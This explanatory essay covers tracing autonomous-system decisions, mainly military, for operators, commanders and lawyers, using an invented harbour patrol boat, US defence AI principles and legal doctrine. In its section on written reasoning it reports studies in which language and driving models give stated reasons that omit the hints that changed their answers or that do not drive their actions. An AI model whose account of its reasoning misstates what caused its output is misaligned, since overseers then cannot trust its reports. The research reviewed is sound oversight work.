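# Tracing the decisions of autonomous systems for operators, commanders and lawyers

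## What it means to trace a machine's decision

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in its surroundings without continuous human control. Examples include some weapons, driverless vehicles and survey submarines. Decision traceability is the ability to follow a machine's action back to the inputs, settings, software and human orders that produced it. The people who need this ability are often non-developers, who must use, command, test, judge or investigate a system they did not build. For them, a decision is traceable if they can use records and documents to establish what the system did, with what inputs and settings, and why.

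Here, "decision" means that software selected one of several available actions. It does not imply deliberation or intent.

Autonomy is distinct from artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military testers, treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of getting the task done. An autonomous system can run entirely on rules that programmers wrote, but many now also contain learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data.

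### Observe, orient, decide, act

The guidebook describes an autonomous system's operation as a four-step loop, a scheme that began as an account of military decision-making.

In the first step, observe, sensors turn light, sound or radio signals into digital data, and software samples and filters the result. The guidebook counts communications receivers as sensors, so messages from a human operator also enter the loop here. In the orient step, software interprets the data by comparing them with a stored model of the world, the system's configuration and the mission settings (the limits, priorities and permissions that people load before or during a task). Recognition software labels objects at this stage, and the system may combine a radar echo and a camera image into one "contact". In the decide step, algorithms compare courses of action and select one, and an arbiter program determines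 which goal takes priority when two conflict. The designers' algorithms fix in advance which choices are available. In the act step, the system turns the selection into movement, or into something less visible such as a message to the operator, and the loop then repeats.

An autonomous system observes and acts in the outside world, but it orients and decides inside the computer. A witness on the shore can therefore report what a boat did and what was in front of it, but there is no record of what the software took that object to be unless the machine stores one. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that noise, delay or poor calibration in one component can cause growing problems through the rest of the loop, so a fault may begin at a different step from the one where the action visibly goes wrong.

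Autonomous systems usually combine rules with learned components. In the guidebook's example of a driverless ground vehicle, a learned component interprets the camera video, navigation software may plan the route with hand-written rules, and another component uses both outputs to control braking, steering and signalling. The vehicle might drive alone on a clear road, then stop when it meets a construction crew and signal for a remote operator to take it through. A human order can therefore be part of the history of some of the vehicle's decisions but not others.

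### Six links in one decision

In an invented example, a crewless patrol boat watches the approach to a harbour with a radar and a camera. A learned component gives each contact two scores between 0 and 1, one for "vessel" and one for "debris". The contact gets the label with the higher score if that score reaches a threshold that the operator sets; otherwise the label is "unknown". The boat then follows written rules to hold course for debris, turn away from a vessel, and call the operator about anything unknown.

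One night in this invented story, the operator, tired of calls about driftwood, lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60. At 02:40 the radar picks up something 300 metres ahead, and the camera shows a low, dark shape. The boat holds course and passes a few metres from an unlit skiff with a man in it. In the morning the harbour commander wants to know why the boat neither turned nor called the operator.

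To answer her, someone needs a decision record, the stored data from which a reader can reconstruct one decision. It has to hold six links. (The list is a working one and does not come from a standard.)

| Link | The invented boat at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | Radar echoes and camera frames |
| What the system took the object to be | Debris, with a score of 0.66 against 0.31 for vessel |
| Settings and human orders in force | Threshold at 0.60, down from 0.80 since midnight; no order to turn or stop |
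| Software and model version | Release numbers of the rules and of the learned component |
| Options weighed and option chosen | Hold course, turn away or call the operator; the rules selected "hold course" |
| Action carried out | The heading and speed that the boat actually kept, and its distance from the skiff |

With all six links, the commander can identify two causes. The learned component misread the skiff, and the new threshold allowed the boat to act on that misreading. Under the old threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.66 would have left the contact "unknown" and the boat would have called. Without the third link, the commander would blame the learned component alone. Without the camera frames, she could not tell whether the picture was bad or the component had misread a good one.

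The version numbers matter because suppliers update software. Replay means running the software again on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision, and it is worthless if the version has changed. The last two links can differ because a current or a jammed rudder can carry the boat off the course that its software selected.

A version number identifies how a system behaves only if the software does not change. Some systems keep learning while in use, and the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a set of recommendations from a federal advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, concedes that nobody can trace all the data that shaped them. It suggests instead giving the system hypothetical cases at intervals and keeping its answers. Those answers show how the system tended to behave over time, but they do not record what it did on a particular occasion.

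### What decision traceability is not

Engineers also use "traceability" to mean requirements traceability, the ability to follow a requirement forward to design, code and test, and back again. If the contract for the invented boat requires it to call the operator about any contact it cannot classify, the supplier can trace that requirement to the rule in the code and then to the test that the rule passed. Even a flawless chain of this kind would not include the threshold in force at 02:40, because it was completed before the boat left the quay.

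A simple log, a running list of events, has the opposite weakness. If the same invented boat stores only the time, its position and the words "debris, hold course", an investigator learns what happened and under which label, but nothing more. Even hours of video would not help if nothing tied a particular frame to a particular command.

Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable reason for an output. If the boat's control screen had shown "debris: low in the water, no lights" at 02:40 and kept no copy, the operator would have had a reason at the time, but nobody could have checked it the next morning. That reason might also have been wrong, since software can produce a plausible sentence that has little to do with what affected the score. The Defense Innovation Board also distinguished explainability from traceability. It discussed explainability under reliability, as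 a possible aid to verification, and thought that the amount needed should depend on the mission's stakes.

Transparency is openness about how a system works in general. The boat's invented supplier could publish its source code and a full account of its training data, and an outsider could study how boats of this type treat driftwood without learning what this one did that night. The board describes a real case of the reverse, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a dispute over the automated system Idaho used to allocate Medicaid benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not shown recipients the formula. In 2016 a judge held that the programme arbitrarily deprived them of property rights, and an examination of the tool found flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different populations. The board was unsure whether the system was AI or just a formula. If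 it was a formula, an official who had it could presumably have recomputed any award from the recipient's figures, but the recipient could not.

Decision traceability can likewise exist without the rest. Suppose the invented boat's six links survive in a confidential file, with no published code, no paperwork leading back to the contract and no generated reasons. An investigator with access can rerun the frames with the threshold at 0.80, see the software select "call the operator", and conclude that the setting made the difference. The record may not explain why a skiff scored 0.66 as debris. A trace explains a decision by giving its causal history, which may not extend inside a learned component.

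### From "technical experts" to "relevant personnel"

In US defence policy, the clearest sign that non-developers have a claim to this kind of knowledge is a change of wording. In October 2019 the board recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It chose "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved that May. The Department adopted its own version on February 21, 2020, according to a later memorandum from the Department of Defense (2021), and announced it three days later. The final text, given in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), differs from the draft as follows.

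| | Board's draft, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the duty attaches to | "DoD's AI engineering discipline" | "The department's AI capabilities" |
| What must be true of it | "should be sufficiently advanced" | "will be developed and deployed" |
| Who must understand | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| What they must understand | The technology, development processes and operational methods | The same |

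The first two rows matter as much as the third, which gets the attention. Skilled engineers alone could have satisfied the draft, regardless of what the users knew. The adopted text applies the duty to the AI capabilities themselves, extends it to deployment, and changes "should" to "will". The people who must understand are now those relevant to the capability, and they can include people who have never written code.

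A smaller change is harder to interpret. The draft uses "including" to list "transparent and auditable methodologies" and design documents among the things that experts understand. The adopted text uses "including with", which makes them look more like the means by which people come to understand. *A Closer Look*, published by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office in charge of carrying out the principles, also includes "with". The 2021 memorandum omits it, so the word is weak evidence of a change in meaning.

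Neither the Department's announcement nor the JAIC page explains why "technical experts" was replaced. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then the center's director. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he attributed most of the differences from the draft to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department. He also pointed to "relevant personnel" as a place where the final text went further than the board, which describes the effect of the edit without explaining why it was made.

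The Defense Innovation Board's commentary contains a better argument for the wider phrase than any official gave. The board reasoned that machines have no legal or moral agency, so responsibility stays with people, and that a commander or operator can bear it only with training, awareness of the situation and appropriate information about the system's behaviour. It compared this to consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who orders the use of a system that nobody has explained to her would not meet the "informed" condition. Elsewhere in the document, the board wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers all need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. The phrase "technical experts" therefore fit poorly with the board's reasoning, and the adopted wording fixed this, whether or not the lawyers intended it.

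Neither version, though, requires a record of any single decision. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* said that decisions made by automated systems should be "traceable", a natural reading of the word that goes beyond the text. The principle requires people to understand the technology and the methods behind it, and the invented harbour commander could have had that understanding without any data from 02:40. The board came closer to asking for such records in its commentary, which separated traceability during development, based on design documents and data sources, from traceability in deployment. For deployment, it suggested reviews after a mission and logs of who used a system and for what purpose. It also noted that small platforms with little weight or power to spare may not be able to store the data that such reviews need.

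The adopted text does not define "relevant" either. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists roles whose holders should get enough information from the system to do their jobs: operators, maintainers, engineers, programmers, managers, teammates, allies, mission and operational commanders, and testers. Lawyers are not on the list, perhaps only because it covers people who interact with the machine, but the board had named legal advisers alongside commanders and operators six years earlier.

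## Why the designers cannot explain the behaviour on their own

The change from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" would matter less if the experts could answer everyone else's questions. The commander in the invented harbour could then telephone the boat's supplier and ask why it held course towards the skiff. The argument that this call would not be enough has four steps. ("Designers" here covers everyone who specified, programmed, trained or assembled the system.)

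1. Explaining an action means saying why the system did this and not something else, in that situation.
2. The answer depends on what the learned component picked up in training, the inputs at that moment, the mission settings, the workings of other suppliers' parts, and any changes since delivery.
3. The designers usually lack some of these facts.
4. People also ask whether the action was lawful and matched the commander's intent, and engineering cannot settle either question.

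If all four steps hold, the designers cannot fully explain the behaviour on their own. They might still be able to explain most of it, and some of their ignorance might be their own fault.

### Why this and not that

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) report in *Explainable AI* that most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation think every why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q is what the questioner expected. In their example, Mr Jones opens a window because he is hot. That reason doesn't help someone who wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action.

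The same is true of the two causes of the near miss in the invented harbour. The lowered threshold explains why the boat held course instead of calling the operator, and the learned component's misreading explains why it held course instead of turning away.

Putting the question this way also makes explanation easier. Miller and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that an explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases. An explainer can say why the boat didn't call without knowing why the skiff scored 0.66. A gap in the designers' knowledge therefore prevents only the explanations that depend on the missing fact.

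Miller and colleagues summarise research in which people generally prefer causes close to the event, but trace the chain further back when it leads to a human action or something abnormal. In the boat's case, it leads to a tired operator changing a setting at midnight. The explanation the commander is most likely to want therefore includes something that happened long after the designers had finished their work.

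### What the component learned

Designers choose a learned component's structure, training data and training goal, but they do not write the patterns it uses. The Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 calls such a component a black box when the reasons for its outputs are obscure. The guidebook warns that evaluating the internal algorithm directly can be impossible, because the patterns depend on the training data as well as on the code and the design objectives. In its example, a driverless vehicle might stop whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. The engineers would have meant the vehicle to recognise stop signs, and on most roads it would appear to do so.

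Researchers disagree about how deep this ignorance goes. Schraagen (2024) writes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that the workings of a deep neural network, which calculates with tens of millions of parameters, are inherently incomprehensible to humans. Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people build software for a purpose, through choices and assumptions, and can always understand it at the level of its design and goals. In his view, systems become black boxes because of power structures.

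The two mostly address different levels of understanding. Someone who knows what the boat's component is for, what data shaped it and how it performs in tests understands it in Kroll's sense, but still could not say which feature of the camera image raised the skiff's score for debris to 0.66. The commander needs that information if she is asking why the boat didn't turn away. Kroll is right that the boat can be understood, but that kind of understanding does not answer every question about what it did on a particular night.

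### Whether developers can read their own tools

Developers have interpretability tools, programs that show which inputs contributed most to a model's output. Two studies give different reasons to doubt how much these tools help.

Miller and colleagues suspected that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the people who would use them. They checked 22 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and judged 17 to be on topic. Four or five of the 17 cited research on how people explain things (the text and the table differ by one), and only one based its method on such research. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, four used data from studies of human behaviour. Miller and colleagues called this scan illustrative, and it is too old and too small to describe the field today. It also concerns whether specialists' explanations suit other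 people, not whether the specialists understand the model.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they met in everyday work. They then built six such problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data and watched 11 data scientists work through it, each with one of two interpretability tools. For one problem, the researchers had set the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions of high income spiked at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. One of the others said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

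The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and showed some of them doctored charts, in which the least important factors appeared as the most important and vice versa. These charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but made no significant difference to whether they thought it was ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought it was ready.

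The participants were working with somebody else's data and model. Whoever entered all those 38s would have known what the spike meant, so the study is better evidence about engineers who inherit a system than about those who build it. It also used a table of census figures, which is far simpler than camera video. Still, the study shows that people with general expertise in machine learning can misread a particular model, even with a tool made for interpreting models.

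One result supports planning for explanation at the design stage. One tool used a model simple enough for people to plot the effect of each input separately, while another worked out after the fact how much each input had contributed to a more complex model's predictions. People read the charts more accurately with the first tool. The two models were almost equally good at the task itself, with accuracies of 0.907 and 0.904, so choosing the more readable one made almost no difference to accuracy on these data. The result does not show that a readable model could recognise a skiff at night.

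### Reasons that a model writes down

A more recent hope is that the model can explain its own output. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually caused the output. If the chain of thought were faithful, designers could simply read it to learn what produced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a multiple-choice question. When the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* with 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs.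 The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than model size did.

Young also searched for keywords separately in the working text and in the final answer. About 87.5% of the working texts acknowledged the hint in some way, but only about 28.6% of the answers did, so an operator whose screen shows only the answer would see far fewer acknowledgements. Three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger than this variation, but small differences between models may mean little.

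Even a high average rate would not make an individual explanation safe to rely on. At 89.9%, about one changed answer in ten comes with no mention of what changed it, and a reader who doesn't know about the hint cannot tell which answers those are. The review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a different failure, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps, never corrects it there, and still gives the right answer. Some of the computation that produced the answer must have happened outside the written steps.

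For machines that move, the closest evidence comes from driving. Some experimental driving models take in camera images, write a sentence or more about the scene, and then output a path for the car. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on the text in four such models. They kept the images the same and rewrote the text. For example, they could replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the way ahead was clear. If the path depends on the text, it should change a good deal.

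Any change of wording might disturb a model a little, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. For each scene they calculated

effect of meaning = (shift in path after the rewrite) − (shift in path after the paraphrase).

If a rewrite that changed the meaning moved the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.4 metres, only 0.1 metres would count as an effect of the meaning. For comparison, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. Changing the meaning of the text had a small effect by comparison in all four models. In a second experiment, with three of the models, they erased from the video the object that the text had named as important and checked whether the text and the path changed together. They concluded from the two experiments that the written reasoning is only weakly tied to the driving.

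*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result more bluntly, calling the written reasoning of driving models "functionally decorative". Its researchers gave the models contradictory reasoning for the same scene, prescribing emergency braking in one run, a turn in another and hard acceleration in a third. The models still produced nearly identical paths, as long as they had either camera images or the record of the car's recent motion.

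The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests why the text a driving system produces may not explain the path it takes. Generating language is slow for real-time driving, so some designs produce the text and the path in parallel from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. Even when a design allows the path to depend on the text, training tends to produce a system that computes the path directly from the images. The designers know whether the path can depend on the text, but a commander reading a fluent sentence on a screen does not.

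The evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites some work finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, and other work in which models kept producing steps long after settling on an answer. In the studies that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews, models trained to reason at length do better than other models but remain far from perfect. None of these experiments involved weapons or the questioning of developers. They do show that a designer cannot take a model's stated reasons as the explanation without testing that model, and the driving results are poor enough that nobody should assume a good outcome.

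### What happened after the design was finished

The designers were also not on the water at 02:40 and did not see what the radar and camera picked up. They could not have listed the possibilities in advance either. The Department of Defense guidebook points out that weather, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine into billions or trillions of conditions, and that knowing them all while people are still writing the requirements is effectively impossible. A designer can know how the software generally treats low, dark shapes without knowing that it encountered one that night.

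People other than the designers also choose the mission settings. According to the guidebook, initial settings can greatly affect performance but are hard to observe and measure during evaluation. In the invented boat example, the designers know what the threshold does because they built it in. They don't know that it was set to 0.60 unless the boat recorded it, and they couldn't learn from any recording that the operator lowered it because he was tired of driftwood.

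Parts from other suppliers also make behaviour hard to explain. The guidebook describes an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor, and navigation software built on assumptions about how the vehicle can move. It also warns of decision-making components that interact unpredictably because they are black boxes or because they use "deeply buried, undocumented optimization criteria". An optimisation criterion is the quantity a program tries to maximise or minimise, such as travel time. Suppose the invented boat's steering software came from a second supplier, which had made it avoid sharp turns to save fuel but had not documented this. The team that built the recognition component could show that it had labelled a vessel correctly and still be unable to say why the boat turned so late.

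Sometimes the information exists, but its owner won't share it. The guidebook warns government testers that vendors may claim key data as proprietary and refuse to share them, and that vendors may use their own labels and formats if no contract or regulation sets a standard. It also lists vendor secrecy among the reasons people may misunderstand how a system should be used. This fits Kroll's view of black boxes, since nothing about the technology prevents an explanation here and a buyer can secure access through the contract.

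Finally, the system or its job may change after delivery. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could explain what they were doing differently. But an autonomous ground vehicle built for American roads and sent to Britain still operates on the assumptions it was built with, and the people who sent it there know about its new job, while its designers may not.

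Behaviour is even harder to explain when a system keeps learning in use. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that people might barely notice. Such a system can gradually stop performing as required, or lose nearly all of its original training as new experience replaces it. Test results therefore describe the system only as it was when tested. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, adds in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that an enemy could use camouflage or deception to corrupt what the system learns.

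Learning in the field is still mainly a worry for the future, and the guidebook says it is not yet widespread. Areej cites two reports from Ukraine in 2026 of drones that apparently chose targets without human control, but acknowledges that neither drone was adapting to battlefield data. Even without such learning, software updates and new missions are enough to make the designers' knowledge out of date.

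### Lawfulness and intent

Even if the designers had every fact about the machine, they could not say whether holding course was the right thing to do. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that requirements do not spell out ethical action in a form that testers can measure, and that different agencies interpret the same principle differently. It gives the example of a system that commanders badly want for a coming operation. Testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but sending it immediately could save lives. Engineers can estimate how often the system will fail, but they cannot decide for the commander whether that is acceptable.

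The guidebook discusses ethics, but much the same reasoning applies to law. A lawyer who examines a strike needs engineers to tell her what the system could detect and what it did detect. She then applies a legal rule to those facts and to what the people involved knew and ordered. Engineers have no special authority on the rule or on those people's knowledge and orders.

Designers have trouble knowing a commander's intent because commanders leave so much of it unsaid. According to the guidebook, documents describing how forces mean to use a system traditionally omit many assumptions because human operators can be relied on to infer them. A human helmsman in the invented harbour would know without an order that the commander did not want to risk a fisherman's life to spare the operator a few calls. The boat's designers had only what was written down. If the assumption had been written as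 a limit, such as a minimum distance from any unidentified object, engineers could have tested whether the boat kept to it. Since engineers can check behaviour against a stated limit, "not an engineering question at all" goes a little too far. The commander still has to say whether the limit expressed what she wanted.

### How far "not alone" holds

The argument is weakest for small systems that run on written rules. The invented boat has three rules for choosing an action, and its designers could explain completely why those rules selected "hold course", but they would need the record of the six links to do so. Written rules also don't guarantee that designers can explain a system's behaviour once it leaves the laboratory. Schraagen recounts a 1987 study of a rule-based program for diagnosing faults, whose users had to guess what its vague instructions meant and recover from errors that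 led it off track. Although the rules were explicit, technicians still had to work out how to apply what the designers intended to the job in front of them.

A good test record may matter more than an explanation to a commander who is deciding whether to send the boat out, but it doesn't explain why the boat made a particular decision. The guidebook says that extensive testing is the only way to measure some uncertainties about learned components, and it describes simulations that can run through trillions of scenarios. It also says that simulations often miss the complexity of real warfare, and that adversaries hide their plans and tactics. If the boat had passed 99.9% of its trials with unlit craft, the harbour commander would have good reason to use it again, but she still wouldn't know why it held course that night.

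The table sets out, for the invented boat, who could fill each gap in the designers' knowledge.

| What the designers may lack | Who has it | Would a complete decision record supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the learned component learned | Nobody in full | No, although replay can show what changes its output |
| Inputs at 02:40 | Nobody, unless the boat stored them | Yes |
| Mission settings | The operator | The value, but not the reason for it |
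| Workings of other suppliers' parts | Those suppliers | Only what each part put out |
| Changes since delivery | Whoever made or approved them | Software versions, but not what a new mission assumed |
| Lawfulness and intent | The lawyer and the commander | No |

Designers need other people to help explain a system's behaviour because it also depends on settings, changes to the system, other suppliers, and questions of law and intent. Most of these would matter even if every component were perfectly readable. The opacity of learned components gets most of the attention, but it is a poor reason to involve others. It means that nobody can fully explain why a skiff looks like debris to the system, and the designers are still the best people to ask because operators and commanders know even less about it.

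Outsiders also depend on the designers, probably more than the designers depend on them. An outsider needs the designers to explain what a logged number means, which version of the software was running, what data trained it and whether the text on the screen has any influence on the steering. Without them, the commander might have a full set of files that she could not understand. For most fielded systems with learned components, the designers cannot explain the behaviour alone, but the explanation still comes mainly from them.

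It would be a mistake to treat the designers' inability to explain the behaviour on their own as an excuse. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, taking the human operator out of continuous control shifts "tremendous safety responsibility" from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Homeland Security News Wire's commentary describes the danger that responsibility for a mistaken strike becomes hard to assign among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. Arguing that no single one of them can explain the event could easily make that worse.

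Whether ignorance excuses a designer should depend on how it came about. The boat's designers could not have known what would be floating in the harbour that night, and it was not their job to interpret the law. But they chose whether the boat would store its settings, whether to write down what each component optimises, whether to use a complex model when a readable one would have worked as well, and whether to let the system keep learning after delivery. If they left the threshold out of the record to save storage, they cannot fairly claim later that they had no way of knowing it was 0.60.

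## What operators, commanders and lawyers each need to know

At 10 knots, the invented patrol boat would cover the 300 metres to the skiff in just under a minute, and the operator would have only that long to understand the situation and step in. The harbour commander would have days before the patrol to decide whether to send the boat and with which settings. A court hearing a claim from the man in the skiff could take years. All of them depend on the designers for part of the explanation, but each needs it in a different form.

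### Operators

An operator keeps deciding whether to intervene, so he needs to know what the system will do next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses a standard account of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean for your task, and projecting what will happen. An operator who sees a dot on the patrol boat's radar display has reached the first level. He reaches the second when he knows that the boat has labelled the dot debris, and the third when he realises that the boat will therefore hold course and pass within metres of it.

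Puscas also says that an operator's controls should let him see the system's status (observability), tell how it will behave (predictability), and influence it (directability). A log opened the next morning provides none of these. With less than a minute left, the operator can use a few words on a screen giving the label, the next action, and how long he has to change it.

An overly complex display can be worse than a sparse one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, after its crew mistook it for a fighter jet. Puscas blames the ship's complex display, which gave the controllers the false impression that the airliner was descending towards them. Puscas also blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, which kept the controllers from challenging the identification. Simplifying the display is not a complete remedy, though. Many specialists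 Puscas cites think a simple interface only hides a system's complexity from its user.

People are also bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum" in which overseers become less likely to notice critical information and take over in time as the automation becomes more reliable. Asking operators to search for particular objects may help them stay alert, and an expert she interviewed thought operators needed meaningful tasks of their own.

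The operator therefore has to learn much of what he needs before his shift, including when the system misreads things and what makes it call for help. In the invented harbour, lowering the threshold cut the number of calls because the boat no longer called about contacts that scored between 0.60 and 0.80. The operator needed to know that the setting's main effect was to stop calls about any contact in that range, not just driftwood, so silence could now mean that the boat had detected one.

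### Commanders

A commander decides whether to use the system in a particular place and under which settings, and she is responsible for the result. Her questions cover a range of situations, such as how the boat treats small craft at night, who may change the threshold and by how much, and what the boat does if it loses contact with the operator.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) sets out three conditions for holding a commander morally responsible: she must be free to decide, know the circumstances, and be able to act on her intent. Coercion, manipulation or automation bias (the habit of deferring to a machine) removes her freedom. Devitt expects commanders of autonomous systems to reason about probabilities and hypothetical scenarios, and to know a system's logic, main programs, back-ups and halting conditions. That is a lot to expect of an officer with other work to do. The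 harbour commander could probably manage with the halting conditions and a plain account of the three rules.

Most of this thinking has to happen in advance. Devitt points out that some systems act too fast for people to follow, some so slowly that people lose concentration, and some in numbers too large to supervise. She proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises a set of future actions after rehearsing them in simulations that run at a human pace. She models it on the advance care directive, which tells doctors what treatment a patient would want if they could no longer decide.

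Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She replies that people can limit what a machine does and may be able to plan acceptably for some of its functions. That is plausible for keeping a minimum distance from unidentified objects, but less so for a situation that nobody imagined, which is where a commander most needs help.

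William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume that the systems their state issues comply with the law. The assumption holds within the limits set by the weapons review and the document describing the system's intended use, so a commander needs those limits in writing. If the boat's documents set a minimum threshold of 0.75, the commander could not rely on the assumption for a patrol at 0.60.

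Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are legally answerable for violations by their subordinates. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a superior responsible if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and she did not take all feasible measures within her power to prevent or repress it. The doctrine is hard to apply when a machine malfunctions and no human subordinate has done anything wrong, although a commander can still be responsible for her own order.

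Either way, much depends on what the harbour commander knew, and good records can change what she knows. If she had received reports from earlier patrols describing skiffs mislabelled as debris, she could hardly claim afterwards that the next such error was unforeseeable.

### Lawyers before an attack

Lawyers deal with an autonomous weapon when a state reviews it before fielding it, when a commander plans an attack, when someone suspects a violation, and when an injured person sues.

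In a weapons review, a state must determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) gives two tests for the weapon itself. It must not be indiscriminate by nature, so people must be able to direct it at a lawful target and control its effects. It also must not be of a kind likely to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. If the weapon uses an ordinary explosive, autonomy matters mainly to the first test, and the reviewer needs evidence of how well the system distinguishes targets from everything else.

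That evidence has to match the weapon's intended use. Boothby notes that a reviewer need not consider uses outside the intended circumstances, but that a change in those circumstances calls for further legal advice. The reviewer has time to work through long test reports and can then attach conditions for commanders to follow.

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three American processes that often go by the same name: lawyers examine whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon, senior officials examine whether an autonomous weapon satisfies department policy, and testers establish what it can do. All three draw on the same evidence, which can go out of date quickly. A supplier may retrain a model on new battlefield data faster than testers can evaluate the previous version, and even a small change in the data can alter the model's behaviour significantly. Reviewers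 therefore need to know which version the test results describe. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development.

Approval of the weapon does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out precautions for people who plan or decide on an attack:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
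- They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, as far as is feasible.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

A legal adviser may have hours or only minutes to apply these rules, and she needs facts about the specific weapon and the place where it will be used. Salmanowitz describes loitering munitions (weapons that search an area for a target) that detect and attack only radars and cannot recognise nearby civilians. Even if such a weapon identified every radar correctly, launching it at one beside a crowded market could be unlawful. The adviser most needs to know that the weapon can't detect the people in the market, because someone then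 has to look for them by other means.

The adviser also needs to know whether anyone can call the weapon back, and until when. Salmanowitz discusses the possibility that operators load a limit for acceptable civilian harm. If they have, people made part of the proportionality judgement when they chose that limit, and the adviser has to see both the limit and the military objective it was meant for.

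### Lawyers after the event

A mistaken strike is not automatically a violation. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach only if the person did so wilfully and caused death or serious injury. Devitt notes that international case law has developed the "reasonable military commander" standard for proportionality. An investigator must therefore establish what happened, which rule applied, and what the people involved knew and intended.

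The investigator can get the target label and the settings from the decision record, but also needs the orders, the briefings and whatever the operator saw on his screen. The investigator also has to avoid judging the commander in hindsight. A replay might show that a higher threshold would have prevented a strike, but this counts against the commander only if she had reason to know it beforehand.

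Civil litigation depends on different elements. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger consider what courts need in tort cases, where an injured person claims compensation, and discuss defect, fault and causation. They reason from legal doctrine and did not study real trials, so their findings concern what the law makes relevant, not what persuades judges.

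Someone who sues a producer generally has to prove that the product was defective. The defect might be a failed sensor or inadequate training for the conditions in which the system operated. One bad decision may not prove a defect, so a court may ask how often the whole fleet fails and in what situations. It may also need to know whether the producer marketed the system as autonomous, and whether the system alerted its user to intervene at the critical moment.

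A claim against the user usually depends on whether he was at fault. The court has to know when he could rely on the system, what information he had for judging its decisions, and whether he could override it. Buiten and colleagues call part of this a second-order explanation, meaning an account of the explanations the user received. In the skiff case, a court would examine what the manual and the control screen told the operator about lowering the threshold. If they mentioned only fewer calls, his lawyer would have a good argument that the supplier shared the blame.

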